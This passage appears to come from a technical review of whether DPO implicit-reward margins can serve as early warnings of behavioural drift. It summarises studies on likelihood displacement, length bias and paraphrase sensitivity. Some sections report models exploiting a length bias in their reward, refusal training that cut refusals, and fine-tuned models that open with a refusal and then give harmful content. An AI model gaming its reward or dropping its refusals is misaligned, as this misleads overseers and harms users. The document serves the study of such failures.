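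A win rate can also fall for reasons other than over-optimisation. In 2025 Zhang and Ranganath ran an experiment where they knew the true preferences, because a trained judge model (the "oracle") relabelled every training pair and decided the final win rates. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on two datasets and compared each method's win rate with the one expected at its optimum. DPO matched the expected win rate when β kept the model close to the reference model, but fell short when β was low. Reinforcement learning fell far short of its expected win rate.

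To test whether an imperfect reward model was the cause, Zhang and Ranganath replaced it with the oracle, and the results got worse. On the OpenAssistant dataset at β = 0.1, the run with the learned reward model won 66.7% of comparisons with the starting model, while the run with the oracle won 53.7%. The oracle also decides the comparisons, so a model trained with it can't gain by exploiting errors in the reward. They attribute the result to the difficulty of the optimisation, and other researchers should probably rule that out before they interpret a drop in win rate as over-optimisation.

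One result from these runs supports the use of training signals. Across all the reinforcement-learning variants, a lower training loss went with a higher win rate on test prompts (p < 0.001). Those losses are computed on answers the model has just written (on-policy text), so it makes sense that they follow its behaviour better than a margin computed on answers it didn't write. But the setup made a close match more likely, because the training signal and the test judgments both came from the same oracle or from models trained on its labels. In ordinary training, the reward model and the users' judgments have no such common source.

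### Whether a larger margin means a stronger preference

The discussion so far has covered whether margins and quality move in the same direction. Monitoring also requires knowing what a margin's size means, for example whether a doubled margin on a sycophancy pair means that the model's tendency towards sycophancy has doubled.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) provide a partial test in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models scored every answer numerically. The gap between two answers' scores serves as the true strength of the preference. On held-out pairs, the implicit reward of a plain DPO model predicted the preferred answer 71% of the time. The size of its margin correlated at only 0.29 with the score gap, so a straight-line fit would explain less than 10% of the variation. The rank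 correlation was 0.30.

Noise in the scores must explain some of the shortfall in correlation, since a language model's ratings only roughly measure how much better one answer is than another. Still, a model trained with these same score gaps as target margins reached a correlation no higher than 0.34.

Chittepu and colleagues then tried to do better with a second kind of label, which marks the stronger of two preferences. Their method, DPO-PoP, trains the model to give the stronger preference the larger margin. They built the comparisons in two ways. One gave every pair equal representation, and the other drew comparisons at random, so that strong preferences set the direction of training more often. They measured win rates by using a larger reward model to compare each result with plain DPO.

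| Training method | Held-out accuracy | Correlation of margin with score gap | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | – |
| DPO with score gaps as target margins | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| DPO with score gaps as weights | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% |
| DPO-PoP, equal representation | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% |
| DPO-PoP, random comparisons | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% |

The version with by far the best accuracy came third on win rate, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the version with the best win rate, which was no more accurate than plain DPO. Chittepu and colleagues found that the equal-representation version gains its accuracy on weak preferences and loses some on strong ones. They suspect it overfits to near-ties whose labels are mostly noise.

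A smaller experiment suggests that the correlation in the table is not a reliable guide to win rate either. With 5,000 training pairs and strength labels from GPT-4.1-mini, the weighting method had the highest accuracy (64.0%) and the highest correlation (0.15), but its win rate was only 50.7%. DPO-PoP with random comparisons scored slightly lower on both measures and won 62.2% of the time. The judge is fallible, as it agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of prompts in a check, but AlpacaEval, a separate benchmark, also ranked the random version first in both experiments.

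Margins may still work as a drift signal. Chittepu and colleagues correlated margins across different pairs within one model, whereas a drift monitor compares the same pairs across versions. Length, topic and phrasing vary greatly between pairs but stay fixed between versions, so comparing versions removes much of the noise present when comparing pairs. The result does rule out using margins to rank pairs by importance. A rise of 2.0 on one pair and 0.5 on another doesn't mean that the first behaviour has shifted four times as much.

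### Refusals

Refusal should be an easier case than general quality because the behaviour is narrow, a judge can recognise it fairly reliably, and refusals are so similar that a few fixed texts cover much of what a model would say. Two papers from late 2026 use measures of this kind that need little compute.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, study harmless requests that look risky and that models often reject by mistake. For such a request x, with a refusal y′ and a helpful answer y, they define a refusal preference margin:

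$$m(\theta) = \log p_\theta(y' \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is a log-probability margin with the refusal in the preferred position. Their interest is in what happens to it when a developer trains the model to refuse requests that really are harmful. To a first approximation, one small training step changes the margin by

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\big\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\; \bar g_{\text{harm}} \big\rangle$$

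where η is the learning rate, ḡ_harm is the average gradient from the harmful examples, and the other two are the gradients that would teach the model to refuse or to help with the harmless request. The angle brackets measure how far two directions agree. In words, learning to refuse harmful requests raises the margin on a harmless one if the step resembles "learn to refuse this too" more than it resembles "learn to help with this". Chen, Hao and colleagues measured gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that lopsided resemblance.

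The derivation tracks the refusal margin from one training step to the next, which explains why the margin should react early, but it doesn't show that the model's refusals change with the margin. The paper's main experiments report how often models comply, as judged by GPT-5.1, and don't compare those rates with the margin. The rates also show how much the other training examples matter. After ordinary fine-tuning on 500 examples, 100 of them risky-looking requests with helpful answers, Gemma 7B's compliance on a hard set of harmless requests fell from 62% to 58%. The same data raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance on that set from 26% to 66%. The proof isolates the effect of the harmful examples, but a margin measured in practice would reflect the whole mixture.

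In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned code-writing models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. They compared a low-compute measure, the probability that a reply opens with a refusal, with what the models wrote. Both that probability and the rate of actual refusal dropped substantially. Three of the models complied with 97–98% of harmful requests in one benchmark. A simple classifier applied to the same models' internal states could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, so a monitor built on that classifier would have missed the change.

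Tian and colleagues also suppressed refusal openings directly by altering the activations in one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The share of successful attacks rose from about 10% to 63% on 30 requests. The alteration may have affected more than the first words, but the result is consistent with the idea that a low probability of opening with a refusal is a bad sign.

A high probability of a refusal opening was much less reassuring. After harmful fine-tuning of the same model, Tian and colleagues grouped 110 harmful requests by this probability and read the model's responses.

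| Probability of a refusal opening | Requests | Began with a refusal, then gave harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

The margin follows what the model writes in the expected direction, but only loosely. Even when the model was almost certain to start by refusing, it went on to supply the harmful material about two times in three. A low margin is therefore a useful warning, but a high one does not show that the model will withhold harmful material.

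This result matters for the short refusal pairs described in the previous section, which contain little more than an opening such as "Sorry I can't". A model could keep a large margin on every pair and still comply a sentence later. Longer test answers should help, because the model scores each token of a complete refusal given the refusal so far, and a model that tends to switch to complying will assign the later tokens lower probabilities. The scored text should also include the end-of-answer token. Otherwise, the margin doesn't reflect whether the model would keep writing after the refusal.

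### Whether the margin moves first

The experiments above provide little evidence about timing. Tian and colleagues compared openings with outcomes in a single fine-tuned model, and Chittepu and colleagues compared finished models with one another. Chen, Malladi and colleagues followed a model through training and found that ranking accuracy on fixed pairs was still rising when the win rate began to fall. A developer who trusted ranking accuracy would therefore have become more confident as the answers began to get worse.

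None of these studies tracked the margins of a model already in public use on fixed pairs to check whether they shifted before its behaviour did. The case for using margins as an advance warning therefore rests on the argument that probabilities must change before frequent outputs can. That argument is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that the margin will move in the right direction. In the invented example, version 1's probabilities also changed first, and its margin moved the wrong way.

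## Margins that grow while the preferred answer becomes less likely

A margin fixes only the difference between two rewards, so very different models can have the same one. Take again the pair to which the reference model gives log-probabilities of −50 (preferred) and −52 (rejected), with β = 0.1. Each of these tuned models has a margin of 1.0:

| Tuned log-probabilities (preferred, rejected) | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Preferred answer against the reference model |
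|---|---|---|---|
| −38, −50 | 1.2 | 0.2 | about 160,000 times likelier |
| −48, −60 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 7 times likelier |
| −58, −70 | −0.8 | −1.8 | about 3,000 times less likely |

The preferred answer is about 22,000 times less likely at a log-probability of −58 than at −48, but the margin, reward accuracy and loss are identical. In the model with log-probabilities of −38 for the preferred answer and −50 for the rejected one, the rejected answer has also become more likely, which would matter a great deal if it were instructions for a weapon.

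Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for when training reduces the loss while the average log-probability of preferred answers falls. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, found that DPO lowered the average log-probability of preferred answers on a held-out test set as well as on the training data.

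A fall in the likelihood of a preferred answer matters mainly because similar answers may have become less likely too. The model would almost never write that exact text anyway. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a single training step in favour of one answer also raised the likelihood of lightly edited versions of it, and barely affected unrelated answers. A fixed test answer therefore represents similar texts. If it becomes less likely, a developer needs to know whether they did too, and which answers became more likely instead.

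### Why the two answers move together

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace the joint movement to what they call gradient entanglement. Let g_w be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability, meaning the direction in which to change the model's weights to raise it fastest, and let g_l be the same for the rejected answer. A DPO step moves the weights along g_w − g_l. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

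$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) &\approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right)\\
\Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) &\approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

where C is a positive number that depends on β, the learning rate and the current margin. The inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is large when the same weight changes raise both answers. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. To this approximation, a step on a pair always widens that pair's margin, whatever happens to the two answers separately.

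The preferred answer's log-probability rises only if the inner product is smaller than ‖g_w‖², and the rejected answer's falls only if the inner product is smaller than ‖g_l‖². Suppose ‖g_w‖² = 4, ‖g_l‖² = 9 and the inner product is 5. With C = 1, the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 4, so the margin between them grows by 3. If the two squared norms are swapped, the log-probabilities rise by 4 and 1, and the margin again grows by 3. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected answer had the larger gradient, which fits the more common pattern of both answers becoming less likely.

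Shared wording is one reason for a large inner product. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred answer became more likely when the answers were single words, "Positive" or "Negative", but less likely when both answers continued with the same word, as in "Positive sentiment". A longer shared ending lowered its probability further.

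Their theory explains this word by word. The step makes the preferred answer's distinguishing word more likely, as intended. It also pushes the probability of the shared ending up after "Positive" and down after "Negative", and these pushes largely cancel because the contexts are so similar. The theory assumes that the model already gives the ending a higher probability after the preferred word. This makes the upward push weaker than the downward one, so the ending becomes less likely overall.

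The condition is only approximate. In the runs with shared endings, the measured gradients still satisfied it, so the preferred answers should have become more likely, but they did not. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the small-step approximation caused the mismatch. Measuring the two log-probabilities is more reliable than using the condition and takes less computation.

Pairs of closely matched answers make good tests, as an earlier section explained, but they are also the pairs most likely to cause displacement when used for training.

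### Where the lost probability goes

According to Yuan and colleagues' theory, one-word answers should be safe from displacement, but Razin and colleagues found displacement with them too. The two results rest on different assumptions. Yuan and colleagues' proof for one-word answers keeps the model's hidden embedding, the internal vector from which it computes the next token, fixed and assumes that the model spreads its predictions evenly over some set of tokens. Razin and colleagues let the hidden embedding change during training.

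A model scores each token by comparing the hidden embedding with a vector that belongs to the token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the hidden embedding in the direction of No's vector minus Never's vector. In an invented example, the vectors have two coordinates, one for negation and one for emphasis. "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 1) and "Yes" is (−2, 0), so the push is (−1, −1). After a step of size one:

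| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −2 | 85% | 24% |
| Never | −4 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Yes | +2 | 5% | 76% |

Training raised the log-probability margin of "No" over "Never" from 2.1 to 4.1, as intended. But both words express negation, "Never" more strongly, so subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves a push away from negation in general.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO, each on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model would make a given statement, such as that the ends justify the means. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the largest drop in the probability of "No" was from 85% to 1%, averaged over the runs. After five training steps, "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points on average. By step 25, most of the probability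 had moved to a lower-case "no". The shift towards "Yes" lasted only a few steps, so a test of the finished model would have missed it.

Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%, an even larger fall. The lost probability went to the same word with different capitals or spacing, which no user would mind, so the size of a fall is not a good measure of its harm.

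### Refusal training that produced fewer refusals

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most harmful requests. They took about 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and sampled two answers to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both answers were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. The training set contained 85% of the prompts and nothing to encourage helpfulness.

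| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and refusals fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. The training loss went down in these runs, so a developer watching it would have seen nothing wrong while Llama's refusals fell by more than half. Ranking accuracy would probably not have revealed the problem either, since Razin and colleagues note that the preferred answer often remains more probable than the rejected one during displacement.

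The likely cause is that both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. As with a pair like "No" and "Never", training makes one refusal less likely, and much of the effect is to make refusing in general less likely. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs with two refusals and on pairs with two compliant answers, and refusal rates dropped in both cases. Breaking the ties at random instead of with the reward model made little difference, so the reward model's ranking of refusals doesn't seem to be the cause.

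This is a very clear case of behavioural drift, because training meant to strengthen the target behaviour weakened it. Both models are small and old by current standards, though, and Razin and colleagues do not claim that the effect is universal. They think displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record. They also say it is hard to describe which answers become more likely, except in settings like refusal, where answers fall into obvious types.

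### Finding the pairs responsible

To find the pairs that cause displacement, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the hidden embeddings at every token position of the preferred answer to get a vector H_w, and do the same for the rejected answer to get H_l. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, but with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly, which should make the preferred answer less likely as training proceeds. Calculating the score takes one pass through the data and no training.

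Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score on the UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm datasets. They sorted the preference pairs by score, took groups of 512 pairs from the bottom to the top of the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost, and this held across all groups in every model. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred answers became more likely.

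Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the losses. A theory based only on shared words has difficulty explaining this result. A model can represent two refusals similarly even when they have few words in common, so shared wording is probably one source of similarity among several. Similarity also depends on the model, so scores computed for one model may not apply to another.

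In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs (about 18) with the lowest scores on a version of CHES that corrects for answer length. Training on these pairs raised refusal rates. The smaller set also meant less training, which might explain why refusal rates didn't fall, but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

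### When a fall is expected

A falling chosen reward is not an alarm by itself, because ordinary training often produces one. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues start from the average implicit reward of answers that the reference model itself writes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

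The right-hand side is negative as soon as training changes anything, so this average must be negative too. Suppose the reference model gives a good and a bad answer 50% each, and training shifts them to 80% and 20%. With β = 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.047 and −0.092, and the average is −0.022, even though the model has clearly improved.

The formula covers text written by the reference model, not preferred answers in general. But developers commonly fine-tune a model on the preferred answers first and use the result as the reference model, so it writes answers much like the preferred ones. The average reward of the preferred answers should therefore fall during DPO. Rafailov and colleagues checked this with Pythia 2.8B on a dataset of Reddit summaries. After supervised fine-tuning, the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers both fell as the margin grew. Without that step, the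 average reward showed little trend and the reward of the preferred answers stayed above zero.

Supervised fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, since Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in models trained without it. When they trained the base Llama-3-8B model directly, the probability of "Yes" fell from 94% to 10%. The formula also doesn't show where the probability goes, and it would hold equally for the Llama model that stopped refusing. Rafailov and colleagues themselves warn that DPO started this way makes all the answers in the data less likely and answers outside it more likely.

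The fall in the preferred answers' likelihood does indicate how far the model has moved from the reference model. If the preferred answers were sampled from the reference model, an average chosen reward of −0.8 at β = 0.1 would mean a KL divergence of 8. This distance is useful to know because, in the experiments described earlier, ranking accuracy no longer tracked answer quality when the model was far from the reference model.

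### Losses that protect the preferred answer

Several training methods are designed to prevent displacement, and they change what a margin means. DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1 before subtracting it. In the entanglement formula, this reduces the rejected answer's effect on the preferred one. The three models at the start of this section also no longer tie, because the loss is now lower for models that keep the preferred answer likely. With f = 0.9, the quantity inside the loss is 1.02 for the model at −38 and −50, 0.92 for the one at −48 and −60, and 0.82 for the one at −58 and −70.

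Yang and colleagues measured how often this should help. In a Llama 3-8B model that had been through only supervised fine-tuning, the gradients of the two answers pointed in broadly the same direction for 71% of the pairs in UltraFeedback's test set. Some of the pairs are nearly useless as comparisons. In one, the preferred and rejected answers are both "Female." Any model gives identical answers a margin of zero, so such a pair only pulls the average margin toward zero.

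Yang and colleagues show that lowering f raises the preferred answer's probability but reduces the margin relative to DPO, and they recommend values close to 1. They report that models trained this way beat DPO on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn questions, and in a win-rate comparison. A developer who chose between the two methods by margin alone would probably have picked the worse one.

An older remedy adds a term to the loss that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer. When Yuan and colleagues compared losses on the Reddit summaries, preferred answers became more likely under four methods with such a term and less likely under plain DPO. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the extra term prevented the drop in refusals but raised them less than filtering the pairs did. According to Yuan and colleagues' analysis, anything that makes it easier for the preferred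 answer's probability to rise also makes it harder for the rejected answer's to fall, so with these losses the rejected answer's log-probability needs closer monitoring.

Researchers have not settled on a fix. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) explores other measures of distance from the reference model as a possible fix, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for methods like DPO.

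### What to log besides the margin

The two log-probabilities are worth recording at every saved version, because their direction can change during a run. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a preferred answer whose log-probability rises slowly and then declines. Comparing only the first and last versions could miss this change.

If the preferred answer has become less likely, a developer can help identify what replaced it by scoring a paraphrase of that answer and an answer with the opposite meaning, such as full compliance in a set where both test answers are refusals. An increase in the paraphrase's likelihood would suggest a change of wording, while an increase in the opposite answer's likelihood would suggest real drift. This check follows from how displacement works, but none of the papers above tested it as a monitor, and it can detect only the replacements that the developer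 thought to include.

Sampling the model's own answers has no such gap, and it can take few prompts when the change is large. A drop in refusals from 74% to 33% would be clear with 50 prompts per version, but a drop of five points would take more than a thousand. It therefore makes sense to take a small sample at every saved version and a larger one where the two log-probabilities have shifted in an unexplained way.

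## Margins that move with length, wording or unfamiliar text

Because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, a tiny change that affects every token adds up to more in a longer answer. Suppose an update raises the log-probability of every token in the test answers by 0.02, which makes each token about 2% likelier. A preferred answer of 300 tokens gains 6 and a rejected answer of 200 tokens gains 4. The difference between them grows by 2.0, and at β = 0.1 the margin grows by 0.2. In general, a uniform change of δ per token moves the margin by

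$$\Delta M = \beta\,\delta\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. The update may only have made the model slightly more confident, or more used to the style of the test answers, and neither has anything to do with the behaviour that the pair tests. If the preferred answer had been the shorter one, the same update would have lowered the margin by 0.2.

### Length on fixed test pairs

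These shifts mostly cancel in a large general dataset. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports that preferred answers in HH-RLHF average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The update above would raise the average margin on such pairs by less than 0.01.

Sets that target one behaviour are more exposed to length effects, because the behaviour often affects length. A 20-token refusal paired with a 300-token compliant answer would lose 0.56 of margin, which would look like a weakening of refusals. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues found a milder case with sycophancy in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They collected 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling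 for model and prompt. At four characters per token, that is about 31 tokens, enough to lower a sycophancy margin by 0.06 in the example.

The usual repair is to divide by length. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, replaces DPO's summed log-ratio with its average per token:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

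In the example, both averages rise by 0.02, so the margin doesn't change. Averages are much smaller than sums, and the Limite developers multiply them by a β of 5. This gives the same reward as a sum with β = 0.1 for a 50-token answer, and a smaller reward for longer answers.

Averaging handles uniform shifts well, because a uniform shift moves the summed margin in proportion to the length difference but leaves the averaged margin unchanged. However, averaging distorts concentrated shifts. If an update lowers the log-probability of the opening word "Sorry" by 4 and changes nothing else, the summed log-ratio of a refusal that opens with it falls by 4 whatever its length. The average falls by 0.2 for a 20-token refusal but by only 0.02 for a 200-token one, even though the change to the opening word is the same. It therefore makes sense to log both versions of the margin.

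### Length in the model's own answers

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF and on the Reddit summaries, and sampled 256 answers from each model. The preferred answers in both datasets were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, yet the tuned models' answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data.

To find out why, Park and colleagues computed implicit rewards and fitted a straight line of reward against length. Length explained little or none of the variance in reward on the datasets' own answers, but 30–46% on answers the tuned models had written. They conclude that the implicit reward favours length mainly on text unlike its training data, and that the model exploits this, much as a model trained by reinforcement learning exploits an explicit reward model. The evidence comes from one model size and two fairly small datasets.

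Part of the correlation may be simple arithmetic. When the tuned model writes the text itself, the average implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

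Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so each further token adds to the reward on average. This would happen even if training had never favoured long answers. In text from a fixed dataset, a token can just as well lower the reward, which fits the weak correlation there. But the arithmetic doesn't explain why the answers doubled in length, so Park and colleagues' explanation is probably at least partly right.

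Other models show the same pattern. *LaSeR* (2025) tracks the implicit reward across 32 attempts at one competition maths problem by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. In every attempt, the reward rose as the number of tokens grew, and longer attempts tended to end with a higher reward. Since wrong solutions are usually longer than right ones, the paper rejects implicit reward as a way to judge whether a solution is correct.

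In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a DPO-tuned model write several answers to each prompt, then picked the ones with the highest and lowest implicit reward. The highest-reward answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the lowest-reward ones. After they subtracted a small penalty per character, tuned to remove this gap, the highest-reward answers were on average 21 characters shorter. The corrected reward was still informative, as two models trained further on pairs chosen this way, mixed with some of the original preference data, each gained more than eight percentage points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

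This matters for monitoring because users see on-policy text. A developer might want to score a sample of a model's recent answers by their implicit reward, since this needs no labels or test pairs. Suppose the tuned model diverges from its reference by an average of 0.05 per token. With β = 0.1, 80-token answers would average a reward of 0.4 and 160-token answers would average 0.8, so a new version that only wrote more would seem to have improved. Greater length is also a change in behaviour, but counting tokens measures it directly. Fixed pairs don't have this problem, because their lengths are the same for every version.

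### Training methods that correct for length

A developer can also try to stop training from favouring length in the first place. Park and colleagues add a length term to the quantity inside the DPO loss, which becomes

$$M + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

where M is the ordinary implicit reward margin and α sets the strength of the correction. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and α = 0.01, the term adds 1.0, so the loss treats the pair as partly learned already and pushes less hard on it. Pairs with a shorter preferred answer get a harder push. Anyone reading logs from such a run needs to know whether the logged margin includes this term.

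The correction kept answers close to their original length. In the ordinary run on HH-RLHF, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate peaked there, while length and distance from the reference model kept growing. With the correction, the win rate rose steadily over two passes and finished higher. Park and colleagues suspect that the early peak was partly an artefact of the GPT-4 judge, which favours long answers.

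A model can learn to write shorter answers while its implicit reward remains biased towards length. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) compares Llama models trained by several methods and plots the implicit reward of their answers against the change in length. SimPO, which averages its reward per token, produced shorter answers than DPO, but the SimPO model's implicit reward was just as biased towards length when summed over tokens in the usual way. Two methods that train on numerical reward scores instead of preference pairs showed no such trend. Their scores came from a reward model designed to resist length bias, which may explain part of their advantage.

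A correction for length bias can also go too far. *BA-DPO* (2026) measures this bias as the gap between how well the implicit reward predicts annotators' choices on held-out pairs that differ in length and how well it predicts them on pairs that don't. The gap was 0.13 for a DPO model with half a billion parameters and 0.09 for one with eight billion. Park and colleagues' correction removed 77–89% of the extra length that DPO had caused, but it turned the gap negative, at −0.04 for both sizes, and the models now favoured the shorter answer on the pairs that differed in length.

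### Corrections that move the problem elsewhere

A correction that achieves its aim can still cause a different kind of drift. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against a reward model and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. They tested three penalty strengths, one of them zero, with four random seeds each.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
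|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Without the length penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues call this effect reward bias substitution, meaning that blocking one flaw in a reward redirects training towards a correlated flaw. Hedging is a plausible link here, because phrases that express doubt take up tokens, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to score confident answers well.

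An audit on fixed data can't reliably catch this. Lamparth and colleagues prove this limitation by constructing four cases with the same reward, correction and fixed test data, but different reference models. Any score computed on the test data is identical in all four, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. Yet training on the corrected reward succeeds cleanly in one case and succeeds with a side effect in another, while in the remaining two it replaces one bias with another or lowers quality. Scores on the test data can't distinguish these outcomes because the data doesn't contain the answers that the trained models go on to write. Margins on fixed test pairs have the same limitation.

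To test for substitution, Lamparth and colleagues recommend sampling answers from models trained with and without the correction. Developers would then measure the true quality of those answers, or the best available stand-in for it, along with every unwanted feature that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also recommend repeating the test with at least two different reference models and reporting whether the correction changed the overall scale of the reward. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Their own test can rule it out only among the features that someone chose to measure.

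Substitution requires optimisation pressure, and a developer who only monitors a length-corrected margin applies none. The risk arises when the developer trains on the corrected margin and, to a lesser extent, when they use it to choose which saved version of the model to keep.

Another result from Lamparth and colleagues applies even when a margin is only measured, not optimised. They tested a published method that removes the influence of length from a finished reward model's scores. Across all AlpacaEval answers pooled, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. A margin compares two answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the one to check.

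### Changes of wording

An implicit reward depends more on the exact words of an answer than an explicit reward model does. This difference first appeared as a gap in accuracy. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of reward on the same preference pairs, using Gemma and Mistral models with two to seven billion parameters. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments on held-out pairs from the training dataset, and in over 90% on pairs from other datasets. They report that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by only 3% on average, and 7% at most, across five settings with unfamiliar data.

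Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to the way each reward learns. An explicit reward model calculates its score from the hidden embedding at the end of the answer. If training changes only the output layer, one step on a preference pair changes the score of some new answer y by an amount proportional to

$$\langle h_y,\; h_w - h_l \rangle$$

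where h_y, h_w and h_l are the embeddings of the new, preferred and rejected answers. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so what the model learns from one carries over to the others.

Training changes an implicit reward by changing token probabilities, which must add up to one at each position. Training a model to prefer "I agree" makes "agree" more likely after "I", so "concur" may become less likely even though it means the same thing. The formula for the implicit reward compares every token of the new answer with every token of the training answers. In similar contexts, matching tokens raise the new answer's reward, while different tokens that could replace each other tend to lower it. As the previous section mentioned, training on an answer also raises the likelihood of lightly edited copies, which fits this account because the copies share most of their tokens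 with the original.

Razin, Lin and colleagues tested the idea on prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agree and four that disagree, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, far below chance. Training had made the implicit rewards favour agreement in the original wording and disagreement in the paraphrases. Two developers who tested for the same trait with differently worded pairs would have reported drift in opposite directions.

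That experiment used very few distinct answers, which makes memorising words easy. A second experiment used the varied UltraFeedback dataset and six models with one to eight billion parameters. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French and Spanish.

| Test pairs | Explicit reward accuracy | Implicit reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
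| Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code from other datasets | 62.1% | 72.0% |

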